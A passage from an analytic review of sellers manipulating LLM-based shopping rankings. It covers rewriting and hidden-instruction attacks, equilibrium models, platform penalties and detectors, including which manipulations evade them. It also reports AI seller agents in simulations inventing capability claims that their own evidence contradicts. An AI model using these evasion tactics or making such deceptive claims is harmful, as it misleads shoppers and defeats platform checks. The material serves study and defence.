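Sellers face a dilemma only if attacking helps the individual seller, and that may no longer be true. In the E-GEO tests described earlier, hidden instructions lowered a product's rank by almost four places on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A seller has no reason to attack a model that responds this way, whatever rivals do.

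### Ordinary rewriting and a fixed number of places

Puerto and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary rewriting on GPT-4o-mini. They took their two best methods, the summary at the top and the combined rewrite, and increased the number of sellers using each from one to all ten. At each adoption rate they calculated

average gain = average over adopters of (rank when nobody rewrites − rank now)

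A lone seller who added a summary gained 0.36 places for Amazon goods and 0.24 for video games. The gain shrank steadily as more sellers adopted the method and approached zero when all ten did.

The end of that curve is a matter of arithmetic. If the ranks always have the same sum, the average gain of all ten sellers has to be zero, even for a brilliant method. The way the gain declines before that point is more informative. A lone adopter's 0.36 places come from nine rivals, who lose 0.04 places each on average. If these effects simply add up, each of *m* adopters gains

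0.36 − 0.04 × (m − 1)

This gives each adopter a gain of 0.20 places when five sellers rewrite and zero when all ten do. A seller who doesn't rewrite while the other nine do would lose 0.36 places. Rewriting therefore leaves a seller 0.36 places higher than not rewriting, however many others rewrite, even when nobody ends up above their original rank. This is only a simple model, and Puerto and colleagues did not report how the holdouts fared.

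They call the competition zero-sum, unlike the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found, in which the sellers' total number of recommendations falls. In a zero-sum contest the total is fixed, so when everyone rewrites, the sellers end up roughly where they began, minus the cost of rewriting. If that cost is more than trivial but less than the benefit to each seller, the contest also becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because all the sellers spend money on rewriting without gaining from it.

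### Unknown brands against a famous one

When the number of recommendations is fixed, the benefit of copying can also go to a seller who did nothing. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) listed one real skincare brand, such as CeraVe, with nine invented ones that had identical specifications. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product. Some of the invented brands' listings included claims that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had proved it worked.

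| Invented brands making the claim | Real brand's share of recommendations | Share for each brand making the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Invented brands without the claim received no recommendations in 1,414 trials where at least one rival made it. The result doesn't quite fit Chu and Hou's description of it as a prisoner's dilemma, because the invented brands also received no recommendations when none of them made the claim. Compared with that starting point, they did slightly better when all of them made the claim, and a brand that didn't make it while others did was no worse off.

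Chu and Hou think the claim stops distinguishing the products once many brands make it, so the models rely on brand familiarity instead. The invented brands also used the same template, and a model might discount a claim that appears nine times in nearly identical words. Real competitors would phrase their claims differently, so the famous brand might recover more slowly.

### Rewriting with the rivals in view

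If copying destroys an advantage, a seller could look at what rivals have done and choose something different. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a small language model to do this. It reads the query and all five competing pages, then chooses which of 15 kinds of rewriting to apply to the target page. For its training, a search program tried up to 50 combinations per page, and the model learned to prefer the best one to a similar but worse one.

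The test used 1,000 queries from the original GEO study, few of which concern products. Between none and four of the target's four rivals had rewritten their pages, using a mixture of older methods. The score is the page's share of the answer, with extra weight for early sentences, so an equal share is 20%. The table shows the share with no rewritten rivals and the average across all five levels of competition, from none to four:

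| Target page | gpt-oss-120b, no rewritten rivals | gpt-oss-120b, average | Llama 3.3 70B, no rewritten rivals | Llama 3.3 70B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.0% | 18.0% | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Statistics added | 23.1% | 21.7% | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| AgenticGEO, an earlier automated method | 28.0% | 25.2% | 26.8% | 23.6% |
| Competitor-aware rewriting | 32.6% | 29.9% | 29.6% | 25.9% |

Unedited pages lost visibility just because rivals rewrote theirs. On gpt-oss-120b, when all four rivals had rewritten their pages, a target page rewritten in only one way did worse than an unedited page had done against unedited rivals. The five shares add up to about 100%, so the rivals must have gained what the target lost. This result therefore doesn't show a prisoner's dilemma, in which every seller would end up worse off.

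Competitor-aware rewriting had the highest share on both models. Sourirajan and colleagues also say that it declined most slowly as competition increased, by 11.4% between no rewritten rivals and four on gpt-oss-120b, but their averages don't support that. On gpt-oss-120b, the average for competitor-aware rewriting was 8% below its score without competition, compared with 6% for added statistics. On Llama it was 12% below, the largest drop of any method tested.

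Only the target page was rewritten with the new method, so the experiment still shows only what happens when one seller uses it. If all five pages were rewritten this way, each would again get about a fifth of the answer on average. The rewrites also strayed from the original pages. An automated judge's faithfulness score fell from 8.29 for unedited pages to 4.90 for rewritten ones, although the prompts forbade invented quotations and sources. Sourirajan and colleagues note that the score can't distinguish a false addition from a true one.

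### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

Sellers can also keep revising their text as the winners change. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated 20 rounds of this, using 20 queries from each of the six domains in C-SEO Bench. Each round had three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query in five shuffled orders.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count and readability, and picked the five that best predicted success.
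3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to preserve the facts.

Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each document's quality from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues then measured whether documents that resembled the winners were also good:

ρ = Spearman correlation between closeness to the winners' features and quality

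| Domain | ρ at the start | ρ after 20 rounds | Quality at the start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, so the features that sellers copied became less related to quality. But the documents didn't necessarily get worse, and in retail their average quality rose slightly. The correlations were weak from the start, and the decline was not steady. In retail, ρ had dropped to 0.008 by round 5 and then partly recovered, so it's hard to say what would happen over another 20 rounds.

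As a control, Gao and colleagues repeated the process with randomly chosen features as the target. In retail, ρ rose by 0.001, compared with a fall of 0.047 when sellers copied the winners. In news, it fell by 0.036 instead of 0.104. This suggests that copying the winners weakens the link more than rewriting alone does. In debate, ρ rose by 0.014 instead of falling by 0.065, but that comparison is less clear because the control started from a much lower ρ (0.009 compared with 0.104).

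The ranker stayed the same for all 20 rounds. A real platform could change its model or prompt when sellers learn to exploit it. That might restore the link with quality or give sellers new features to copy. The simulated sellers also had unusually clear information about what was winning, and they did not try to anticipate their rivals.

### When competition makes the claims less true

Sellers competing for customers may preserve the facts less carefully than the rewriter in CHASE was told to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on whichever of two sales pitches more simulated customers preferred. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from a method with which Llama-3.1-8B won about 56.3% of contests against its untrained version, while the share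 of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. The deception figure comes from a second method, with which the model won 55.9% of contests and the share rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, found a much larger effect without any training. They set up two markets of ten real tools each, one for fetching Amazon data and one for Instagram data. Each tool had its own AI agent, which rewrote the tool's description over many rounds. The agent could see rival descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool, and its only instruction was to get its own tool selected more often. The buyers, also AI agents, chose tools from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could answer each question.

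All five models that acted as sellers wrote descriptions claiming more and more kinds of data, including kinds that the tools usually failed to return. In seven of the ten combinations of model and market, the most capable tool's share of selections fell by at least ten percentage points. With four of the models, buyers mostly moved to other capable tools and got answers about as often as before.

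The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, copied the most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly indistinguishable. Its final Amazon descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list. The share of questions they got answered fell from 89% to about 30% in the Amazon market, where choosing at random would give 28%, and from 77% to 40% in the Instagram market.

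Each buyer still chose one tool, so the sellers as a group lost no selections, but the buyers were worse off. The buyers saw no prices, ratings or vendor names, which most online shops provide. That information would help a shopper tell the products apart even if every description made the same claims.

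## Equilibrium models of sellers competing for a ranking

Experiments show what happened in particular markets over a limited number of rounds. Economists use models to study where competition for a ranking ends and how a platform could change the outcome by changing its rules. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per seller, in which no seller can gain by changing only their own choice. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the two blender sellers are in equilibrium when both manipulate.

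### Copying the winners

The theory began with ordinary search engines. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) starts from the fact that a ranking gives authors a reason to rewrite their pages, which changes what the search engine must rank next. Even honest rewriting can leave users worse off. Suppose only one page explains how to repair a blender, and it also explains how to choose one. If the page ranks poorly for choosing a blender, its author may cut the repair section to make the page more focused. The page may then rank higher, but users can no longer find the repair instructions. One remedy the paper describes is for the search engine to sometimes swap two pages of similar relevance so that the one covering more topics ranks higher.

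Web page authors rarely know how a search engine ranks pages, so they learn mainly from which pages come first. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) gives a formal reason to copy those pages. Suppose a page ranks higher the closer it is to an ideal that its author doesn't know. If each author wants to limit the most they could lose by guessing wrong, imitating earlier winners is an equilibrium. The CHASE simulation doesn't test this, because its sellers copied the winners by design.

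Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *LEMSS*, came closer to a test. They had small language models compete as authors over 30 rounds for each of 30 searches with commercial intent. Each author saw recent documents and their ranks but not the ranking method, a conventional search formula. The winning documents grew more alike over time, and the authors made ever smaller changes, as they would near an equilibrium. When Google's Gemma 2 wrote all five documents, only about half were still distinct at the end. The choice of writing model affected the contest more than the choice of ranking method, so sellers who all use the same chatbot may end up with very similar listings.

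The language models' documents were also more alike than those of students in a similar contest, though outright copying was only slightly more common. After seven rounds, the length of the students' contest, an average of 3.6 to 3.75 of the models' four documents were distinct, compared with 3.8 of the students'.

This work covers legitimate edits in conventional search, and Kurland and Tennenholtz explicitly exclude spam and product search. A theory of manipulation also has to explain why a seller might refrain from manipulating.

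### When restraint can last

Two sellers who meet repeatedly can punish each other, which may keep both honest. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this with two sellers of interchangeable products. They share a market worth 1 per period, and each decides every period whether to attack the ranking. The outcome depends on four quantities:

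- *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds. A seller takes the whole market if theirs is the only attack that succeeds.
- *c* is the cost of attacking for one period.
- *β* is the value of the market when both attacks succeed. It is below 1 because the answers get worse and shoppers lose trust.
- *δ* is what a seller would accept today in place of 1 unit of profit next period.

The table gives one seller's average profit per period, with *c* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.5. A cost of 0.02 would be $50 in a market with $2,500 of profit per period.

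| Situation | Profit | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | R = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this seller attacks | T = 1/2 + p/2 − c | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Both attack | Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Only the rival attacks | S = (1 − p)/2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Suppose each seller stays honest until the rival attacks, and then attacks forever. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. Permanent honesty is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Attacking is worth T now and Q in every later period, or T + δQ/(1 − δ). Honesty is worth at least as much when

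δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

With *p* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.38/0.56, or about 0.68. If *δ* is 0.7, honesty is worth 1.67 and attacking is worth 1.63, so honesty can last. It may not, because both sellers attacking in every period is also an equilibrium. A seller who expects the rival to attack forever does best by attacking too.

### Why a better defense can backfire

If the platform improves its defenses and halves the success rate to 40%, the threshold rises to 0.18/0.24, or 0.75. Sellers with a *δ* of 0.7, who had been honest, now do better by attacking (1.71 compared with 1.67).

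This happens because the defense reduces the damage that had deterred sellers from attacking more than it reduces the gain from attacking alone. Halving the success rate *p* also halves the expected gain from a lone attack, *p*/2, from 0.40 to 0.20. But the market suffers only when both attacks succeed, so the damage is proportional to *p*² and falls by three-quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04. A much stronger defense would work, because in this example attacking is worthwhile only if the success rate is between about 17% and 69%.

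Hu also makes the stronger claim that some limits on attack success have no effect. If sellers can choose how strong an attack to use, the most profitable success rate in this example is 43%. A platform that lowered the maximum success rate from 80% to 50% would therefore change nothing.

This result depends on the assumption that both sellers always have the same success rate. A seller who picks a weaker attack then also weakens the rival's retaliation, which a real seller can't do. Later in the paper, Hu gives the sellers separate success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first seller's profit when both attack is then

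Q₁ = 1/2 − p₂/2 + p₁(1 − (1 − β)p₂)/2 − c

This gain always rises with *p*₁. If a stronger attack costs no more, the seller wants the strongest one available, and any limit below that strength reduces the gain. But a limit can be useless if stronger attacks cost so much more that the seller would choose one below the limit anyway.

The earlier result, in which halving everyone's success rate ended restraint, holds even if sellers don't choose their attack strength, but it depends on the grim-trigger threat to attack forever. Hu also considers a milder strategy, tit-for-tat, in which a seller answers each attack with one of their own and then returns to honesty. Restraint then requires δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p. With *c* at 0.02, that threshold is 0.95 at a success rate of 80% and 0.90 at 40%, so a better defense makes restraint easier. Raising the cost of attacks makes restraint easier under either strategy.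 With a grim trigger and a 40% success rate, raising *c* from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.42.

### How well real sellers fit the model

Hu assumes that sellers know an attack's success rate, and estimates it at about 80% to 95% by converting StealthRank's published average ranks. However, an average rank is not the probability of winning the whole market, and StealthRank's strings did much worse under a different evaluation script. Real sellers may not know whether an attack would help or hurt them. In the E-GEO tests, hidden instructions raised products' ranks on some models and lowered them on others, and shops rarely disclose which model they use.

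In the model, sellers also learn after each period whether the rival attacked. Real sellers can read a rival's listing but may not recognize an attack, because tuned sales copy looks much like ordinary advertising. People rarely suspected CORE's fake reviews, for example. A rival's rise in the ranking is weak evidence of an attack, because rankings also vary by chance. Hu acknowledges that restraint would be harder to sustain if sellers had to infer attacks from noisy rankings.

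The model's most realistic assumption is that sellers compete repeatedly. Established blender brands compete for the same shoppers all year, and a brand that decides monthly would value next month's profit almost as highly as this month's. But restraint depends on the seller most tempted to attack, and the owner of a cloned store who expects to be shut down soon has little future profit to lose.

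Most markets also have more than two sellers. Hu concludes that restraint becomes easier once many sellers attack, but the formulas use a successful attacker's profit for every attacker, even those whose attacks failed. Correcting this error makes restraint harder. With ten sellers, a success rate of 80%, and the same *c* and *β* as before, restraint requires a *δ* of about 0.97 instead of 0.68, because a lone attacker can take nine rivals' customers, while the market suffers only if all ten attacks succeed.

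Sales instructions hidden in web pages were rare in late 2025, but this is poor evidence of mutual restraint, because many sellers may not have known about the technique or may have found that it didn't work.

### When rewriting settles down

Hu's sellers choose only whether to attack. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model what publishers write. They represent each document as a point in space, where nearby points have similar meanings. The system builds its answer from the documents and its own knowledge, then divides credit among the publishers, for example through citations. Each publisher's payoff is

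u = share of credit − λ × distance from the original document

The distance term penalizes a publisher for straying from what it wanted to write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Because the shares always add up to 1, edits that stray only move share between publishers, and the penalty lowers their combined payoff.

Publishers take turns making any change that raises their own payoff by more than a small minimum. Whether they stop depends on how the system divides credit among documents. If the document closest to the answer gets all the credit, a tiny edit can win or lose all of it. Some of these games have no equilibrium, and in the simulations the publishers almost never stopped making changes. An agent that buys only its first choice similarly gives one seller the whole sale.

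Dekel and colleagues prove that the process always stops if the system uses every document and credit falls in proportion to a document's distance from the answer. Under this rule, a single number, called a potential, changes by exactly as much as the moving publisher's payoff. Each move raises the potential by at least the minimum, and the potential has an upper limit, so the publishers eventually run out of moves. The proof fails if the system uses only the documents closest to the question, as most search-based assistants do. There is also no guarantee under a smoother version of winner-takes-all, which gives closer documents more credit without giving it all to one. But under that rule, the process settled in every simulation in which the system used all five documents.

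Stability isn't necessarily good for users. In most of the simulations, the winner-takes-all rule produced more relevant answers and citations than the stable rules, but its answers were less relevant when the system relied entirely on publishers' documents. Publishers did worse under winner-takes-all because they strayed further from their original documents. Under every rule, answers became less relevant as the system gave more weight to the publishers' documents.

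The publishers in this model know exactly how each edit would affect their payoff, which real sellers don't. The model also measures users' benefit by relevance alone, so a false claim that a blender has the feature the shopper asked for would count as an improvement.

### Rewarding facts the platform can check

A platform that wants to penalize manipulation must first tell it apart from real improvement. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, model a platform that sees each page before and after a rewrite but not the seller's method. Each page has some true quality and some amount of manipulative style, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two. For mild penalties, the platform's best penalty strength is

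α = max(0, (B − kρ)/D)

*B* measures how much visibility the penalty removes from the seller's rewritten pages, *k* is the loss from also penalizing good pages, and *D* is a positive constant. As *ρ* rises, the best penalty shrinks, reaching zero at *ρ* = *B*/*k*. This could easily matter in a shop, where a penalty on the labeled sections that E-GEO's optimized prompts favored would also apply to many honest listings.

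Xu and colleagues propose rewarding good rewrites as well as penalizing bad ones. Their rule, verifiable-content reward (VCR), gives each page a score:

score = (match with known manipulation patterns × size of the edit) − credit for supported facts

A fact earns credit if the earlier version of the page supports it and the rewrite makes it more prominent. In one example, a rewritten page for earbuds earns credit for eight hours of battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud, but not for "industry-leading". The credit is capped, so a seller can't keep adding facts to earn more. The platform puts pages with low scores earlier in the model's prompt and adds a warning about the manipulation patterns it has found.

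To test VCR, a program rewrote pages over five rounds, adapting to the platform's defense each time. The table shows the results for shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percentage points. Visibility depends on how much of the answer cites the rewritten pages and how early those citations appear.

| Defense | Visibility removed by the defense | Final visibility compared with no rewriting | Net (sum of the two) |
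|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Deleting stock phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 14.4 | +2.2 | 16.6 |

VCR had the highest net score for all nine combinations of three datasets and three models, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points. But the net score is a poor measure of a defense. Let *g*₀ be the pages' visibility before any rewriting, *g*ₐ their visibility after rewriting with no defense, and *g*_d their visibility after rewriting with the defense. Then

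Net = (gₐ − g_d)/gₐ + (g_d − g₀)/g₀ = (g_d/g₀) × (gₐ − g₀)/gₐ

If the rewrites would barely raise visibility without a defense, the net score is close to zero however good the defense is. The table implies that, without a defense, the rewrites made under VCR would have raised visibility by about 19% and those made under the prompt warning by less than 1%. With no defense against the VCR rewrites, the net score would have been about 19, higher than the 16.6 with the defense.

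Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show a smaller benefit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the factual accuracy of the rewritten pages at 0.82 under VCR and 0.78 to 0.79 under the other defenses. The final answers had an average rating of 0.520 under VCR and 0.506 to 0.515 under the other defenses.

VCR checks facts only against the page's earlier version because sellers could fake outside evidence. When Xu and colleagues let the attacker create a supporting web page and checked claims against that instead, many invented claims went undetected. But the earlier version may contain a false claim, and the seller can earn credit by making it more prominent. Sellers earn no credit for adding a genuine new test result, or for a new listing, which has no earlier version to check against.

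### Rewarding past delivery

A platform can also judge sellers by what happened the last time it chose them. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an agent that chose which of 100 websites to consult. The agent saw the profiles the sites wrote about themselves, but not their documents. After each day, a tenth of the sites could revise their profiles using their own past results. Unlike Hu's sellers, they couldn't see what their rivals did.

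After 60 days of real search requests, the sites that revised their profiles had 48.6% more exposure than they would have had with fixed profiles, while the quality of the agent's choices was 1.25 points lower. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, so the competition had stabilized with users worse off.

Guo and colleagues then added a rule based on each site's record. If an earlier answer to a similar request had cited a site, the agent saw that evidence beside the site's profile. The agent skipped a site that had revised its profile if it had chosen that site at least twice for similar requests without citing it. With this rule, the agent chose better sites than it had when all profiles were fixed, and the sites that revised their profiles kept most of their extra exposure. The share of claims without support from past results fell by 43.8%.

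A citation shows that the model used a document, not that the document was accurate. A shop could use stronger evidence, such as records of returns and complaints, but a new seller would have no such records.

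## Detecting manipulated listings

A new seller has no record of returns or complaints, but a platform can inspect the seller's listings from the first day. A detector gives each listing a score, and the platform flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more manipulated listings but raises the false-positive rate, the share of honest listings that the platform flags.

### Four kinds of detector

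Perplexity filters look for unnatural text. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it))

Averaging perplexity over a whole listing can hide a short added string. If a 300-token description has a perplexity of 30 and the seller adds a 30-token string with a perplexity of 2,400, the whole listing's perplexity rises only to about 45. *SCI-Defense* therefore measures perplexity in ten-token windows and uses the highest value.

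Perplexity filters catch optimized strings and little else. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each altered listing by that of the original. The ratio was 9.0 for GCG strings, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF, whose objective rewards readability. It was below 1 for the added sales text and the six strongest rewrites, so a perplexity filter would be less likely to flag them than the originals. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried a perplexity filter on web documents that language models had rewritten without changing the facts. It flagged 15 of 616 rewritten documents (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%). Flagging the same number of documents at random would probably have caught more of the rewritten ones.

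Keyword filters look for promotional language. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 24 words, such as "best", "top" and "ensure", and 54 phrases, such as "must recommend". Their filter flagged 6% of the original descriptions overall, but 20% of those from C-SEO Bench, which include news articles and debate texts. An honest seller could trigger it by writing that a blender's lid locks at the top. Even though the prompt for the tree search banned promotional words, 44% of the texts it produced contained a listed word or phrase.

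A length limit is the crudest check and takes almost no compute. It can catch long arguments like CORE's, which make a listing several times longer than usual.

An LLM judge assesses a description's apparent purpose. Nimase and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-14B one description at a time and asked whether it was meant to manipulate a ranking system. The score was the probability that the model would answer yes rather than no.

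### Why good separation can hide a weak filter

AUROC, a common measure of detector performance, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered listing higher than a randomly chosen original. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The judge's AUROC was at least 0.70 for every method that gained 0.05 NRG or more, and above 0.90 for many of them.

But a platform has to choose one threshold. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of originals, the same rate as the keyword list. They then calculated the *residual gain*, the average NRG if every flagged listing reverts to its original text. The "either" column gives the residual gain when the platform flags any listing that the judge or the keyword list catches, which has a combined false-positive rate of 10%.

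| Method | Judge's AUROC | Edits the judge flagged | NRG with no filter | NRG after judge | NRG after keyword list | NRG after either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank string | 1.00 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| One-shot persuasion | 0.80 | 15% | 0.053 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Tree search, written by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| Tree search, written by Qwen2.5-14B | 0.88 | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
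| Rewrite: all styles combined | 0.91 | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite: quotations | 0.98 | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Rewrite: statistics | 0.96 | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 0.72 | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The combined rewrite has an AUROC of 0.91, yet the judge flagged only 31% of these edits. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no shop would use. As an extreme example, suppose 10 of 100 honest listings are loud advertisements that score higher than every manipulated listing, and the other 90 score lower. The AUROC is 0.90. But a platform that accepts at most 6 wrong flags per 100 honest listings has to set its threshold among the scores of the loud advertisements, so it catches no manipulated listings.

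For three types of rewrite (all styles combined, an authoritative tone, and a summary at the top), the judge mostly flagged edits that had not promoted the target. For example, it flagged 31% of the combined rewrites, but this removed only 14% of their gain. It missed over 90% of the combined rewrites that moved a target to first place.

The judge missed many more tree-search texts written by Qwen2.5-14B than by Llama. Qwen2.5-14B was also the judge, so it may have rated its own style as natural, but one pair of models is too little evidence to be sure.

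The keyword list and the judge catch different methods. The list flagged 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of those with added statistics, while the judge flagged a larger share of the statistics rewrites than of the combined ones. Using both limited every rewrite's gain to at most 0.046, but also flagged one honest listing in ten.

A threshold that suits one catalog may fail in another. Nimase and colleagues chose a threshold to flag 5% of the original descriptions in four of their datasets, but it flagged 43% of those in the fifth, a set of 30 invented products. The false-positive rates also cover only unedited descriptions. The benchmark includes no sellers who add a genuine quotation or test result, and their descriptions might look much like the rewrites that the judge flagged about three-quarters of the time.

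### Scoring five persuasion devices

The judge in *SCI-Defense* has more specific instructions. It scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices that researchers have studied in advertising, propaganda and deception. For each device, the prompt includes examples of ordinary and manipulative use:

| Device | Ordinary use (low score) | Manipulative use (high score) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | One safety certification | A stack of endorsements from laboratories and experts |
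| Social proof | A star rating and review count | A claim that everyone is switching to the product |
| Scarcity and urgency | The shipping time | A warning to order before the product is gone forever |
| Comparative claims | A neutral comparison of specifications | An attack on a named rival |
| Narrative purposiveness | A description of features | A step-by-step argument that ends in a verdict |

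If *m* is the highest of the five scores, the listing's total is

S = max(0.25 × authority + 0.20 × social proof + 0.15 × scarcity + 0.20 × comparison + 0.20 × narrative, b(m))

where b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65) if m is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The platform flags a listing when S reaches 0.55 and moves it to the bottom of the ranking, which displaces fewer honest listings than paraphrasing or shortening every description would.

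The fake review of the Gates hose, described earlier, scored 0.9 for narrative, 0.8 for comparison and 0 for the rest. The weighted sum is only 0.34, but b(0.9) is 0.65, so the system flagged the listing and moved the hose from first place back to tenth. Since the judge scores in steps of 0.1, one device at 0.8 is enough to flag a listing. A text that used all five devices at a moderate 0.5 would not be flagged. Detection depends almost entirely on the b(m) term, because without it the system would catch only 4% to 5% of CORE's attacks at the same threshold.

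Two checks that need less compute run alongside the judge. One is the windowed perplexity filter, and the other tests for inflated relevance, such as an unusual density of search terms. A listing that fails either check also gets a flag.

The test used 576 reasoning attacks and 576 review attacks from the CORE rerun, along with 5,754 unaltered texts. The researchers chose the thresholds using separate queries. They changed the design once after seeing test results, by dropping a measure of similarity between listings. The validation data also favored that change.

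| Detector | Reasoning attacks caught | Review attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed perplexity | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Phrase list published with CORE | 88.9% | 34.4% | 19.6% |
| Length over 3,437 characters | 87.2% | 80.2% | 1.1% |
| Safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Persuasion judge with both checks | 89.6% | 96.2% | 1.2% |

The full system flagged 449 (96%) of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three. The safety classifier flagged almost nothing because the texts contain nothing harmful by its definition.

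The length limit did nearly as well as the judge on reasoning attacks, so the judge may just have been reacting to long texts. To check, *SCI-Defense* compared attacks and honest listings of similar length. In the two length ranges where length alone was close to guessing (AUROC 0.55 to 0.58), the judge still scored 0.93 to 0.95, so it was detecting something other than length. The guided argument seems to matter most, since removing the narrative score cut detection to 58.7% for reasoning attacks and 40.1% for reviews.

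GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and judged them, so the judge may have found its own arguments unusually easy to recognize. Using GPT-4o as the judge left 98.9% of the decisions on 720 texts unchanged, but it comes from the same model family. Paraphrasing the judge's prompt had a larger effect, and only 71.7% of 180 texts about car parts got the same decision in all five scorings. At least one researcher is affiliated with TopCited, a company that already uses the system, so an independent test would be valuable.

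### What the persuasion judge misses

When the researchers cut CORE's texts to the length of honest listings, the length check became useless. The system still separated the shortened texts from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96, but, as in *GEO-BENCH*, good separation did not make the filter effective. The filter lowered the shortened texts' top-three rate only from 17.5–19% to 15–19%, and it missed 172 of the 197 shortened attacks that succeeded.

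The system also did worse on web pages, where it caught 50% of reasoning attacks and 77% of review attacks, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon. Web pages account for 70 of the 82 attacks it missed. An informational page has fewer rivals to criticize, and an argument for it sounds less like a sales pitch.

Other kinds of text gain rank without much persuasion. The researchers ran the system, with its thresholds unchanged, on one-shot rewrites and short added texts:

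| Altered text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Added text: invented endorsements | 100% |
| Added text: fake popularity | 100% |
| Rewrite: invented quotations | 69.8% |
| Added text: exaggerated specifications | 30.8% |
| Added text: gentle mix of several devices | 25.8% |
| Added text: stuffed with search terms | 25.0% |
| Rewrite: cited sources | 12.7% |
| Rewrite: invented statistics | 2.7% |
| Rewrite: confident tone | 2.1% |
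| Rewrite: keyword stuffing | 1.9% |
| Added text: list of every possible use | 0.8% |

For comparison, the system flagged 1.7% of harmless style edits, such as simpler language, so it hardly distinguished them from invented statistics. Most of the manipulations it missed did little damage in this test, because the rewrites rarely moved a product into the top three. The exception was added text stuffed with search terms, which improved the target's rank in 37% of cases, more than any other short text tested.

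The judge in *GEO-BENCH* caught 74% of rewrites with added statistics, while this one caught 2.7%. Part of the gap comes from the stricter threshold, but the AUROC also differs (0.96 compared with 0.75), so the judges must be responding to different things. The *GEO-BENCH* judge is prompted to look for exaggerated or promotional claims in general, whereas an invented number fits none of the five devices well. Many descriptions in *GEO-BENCH* are also short, so a rewrite may stand out more.

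Optimized strings contain no argument, and the persuasion judge flagged none of 1,776 StealthRank texts. The perplexity check flagged 22% of them. Its threshold of 20,000 was calibrated on Amazon and web text and was far too high for these products. A threshold of about 8,800 would have kept false positives at 1%.

A platform could instead train a detector on examples. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) did this for web pages that contain a false claim in fluent prose. They trained a small model to separate such text from accurate rewrites and ordinary pages, and blocked any passage the model placed close to a known type of attack. Attack success fell from 55.7% to 29.2%. Two general safety filters flagged under 1% of passages and had little effect.

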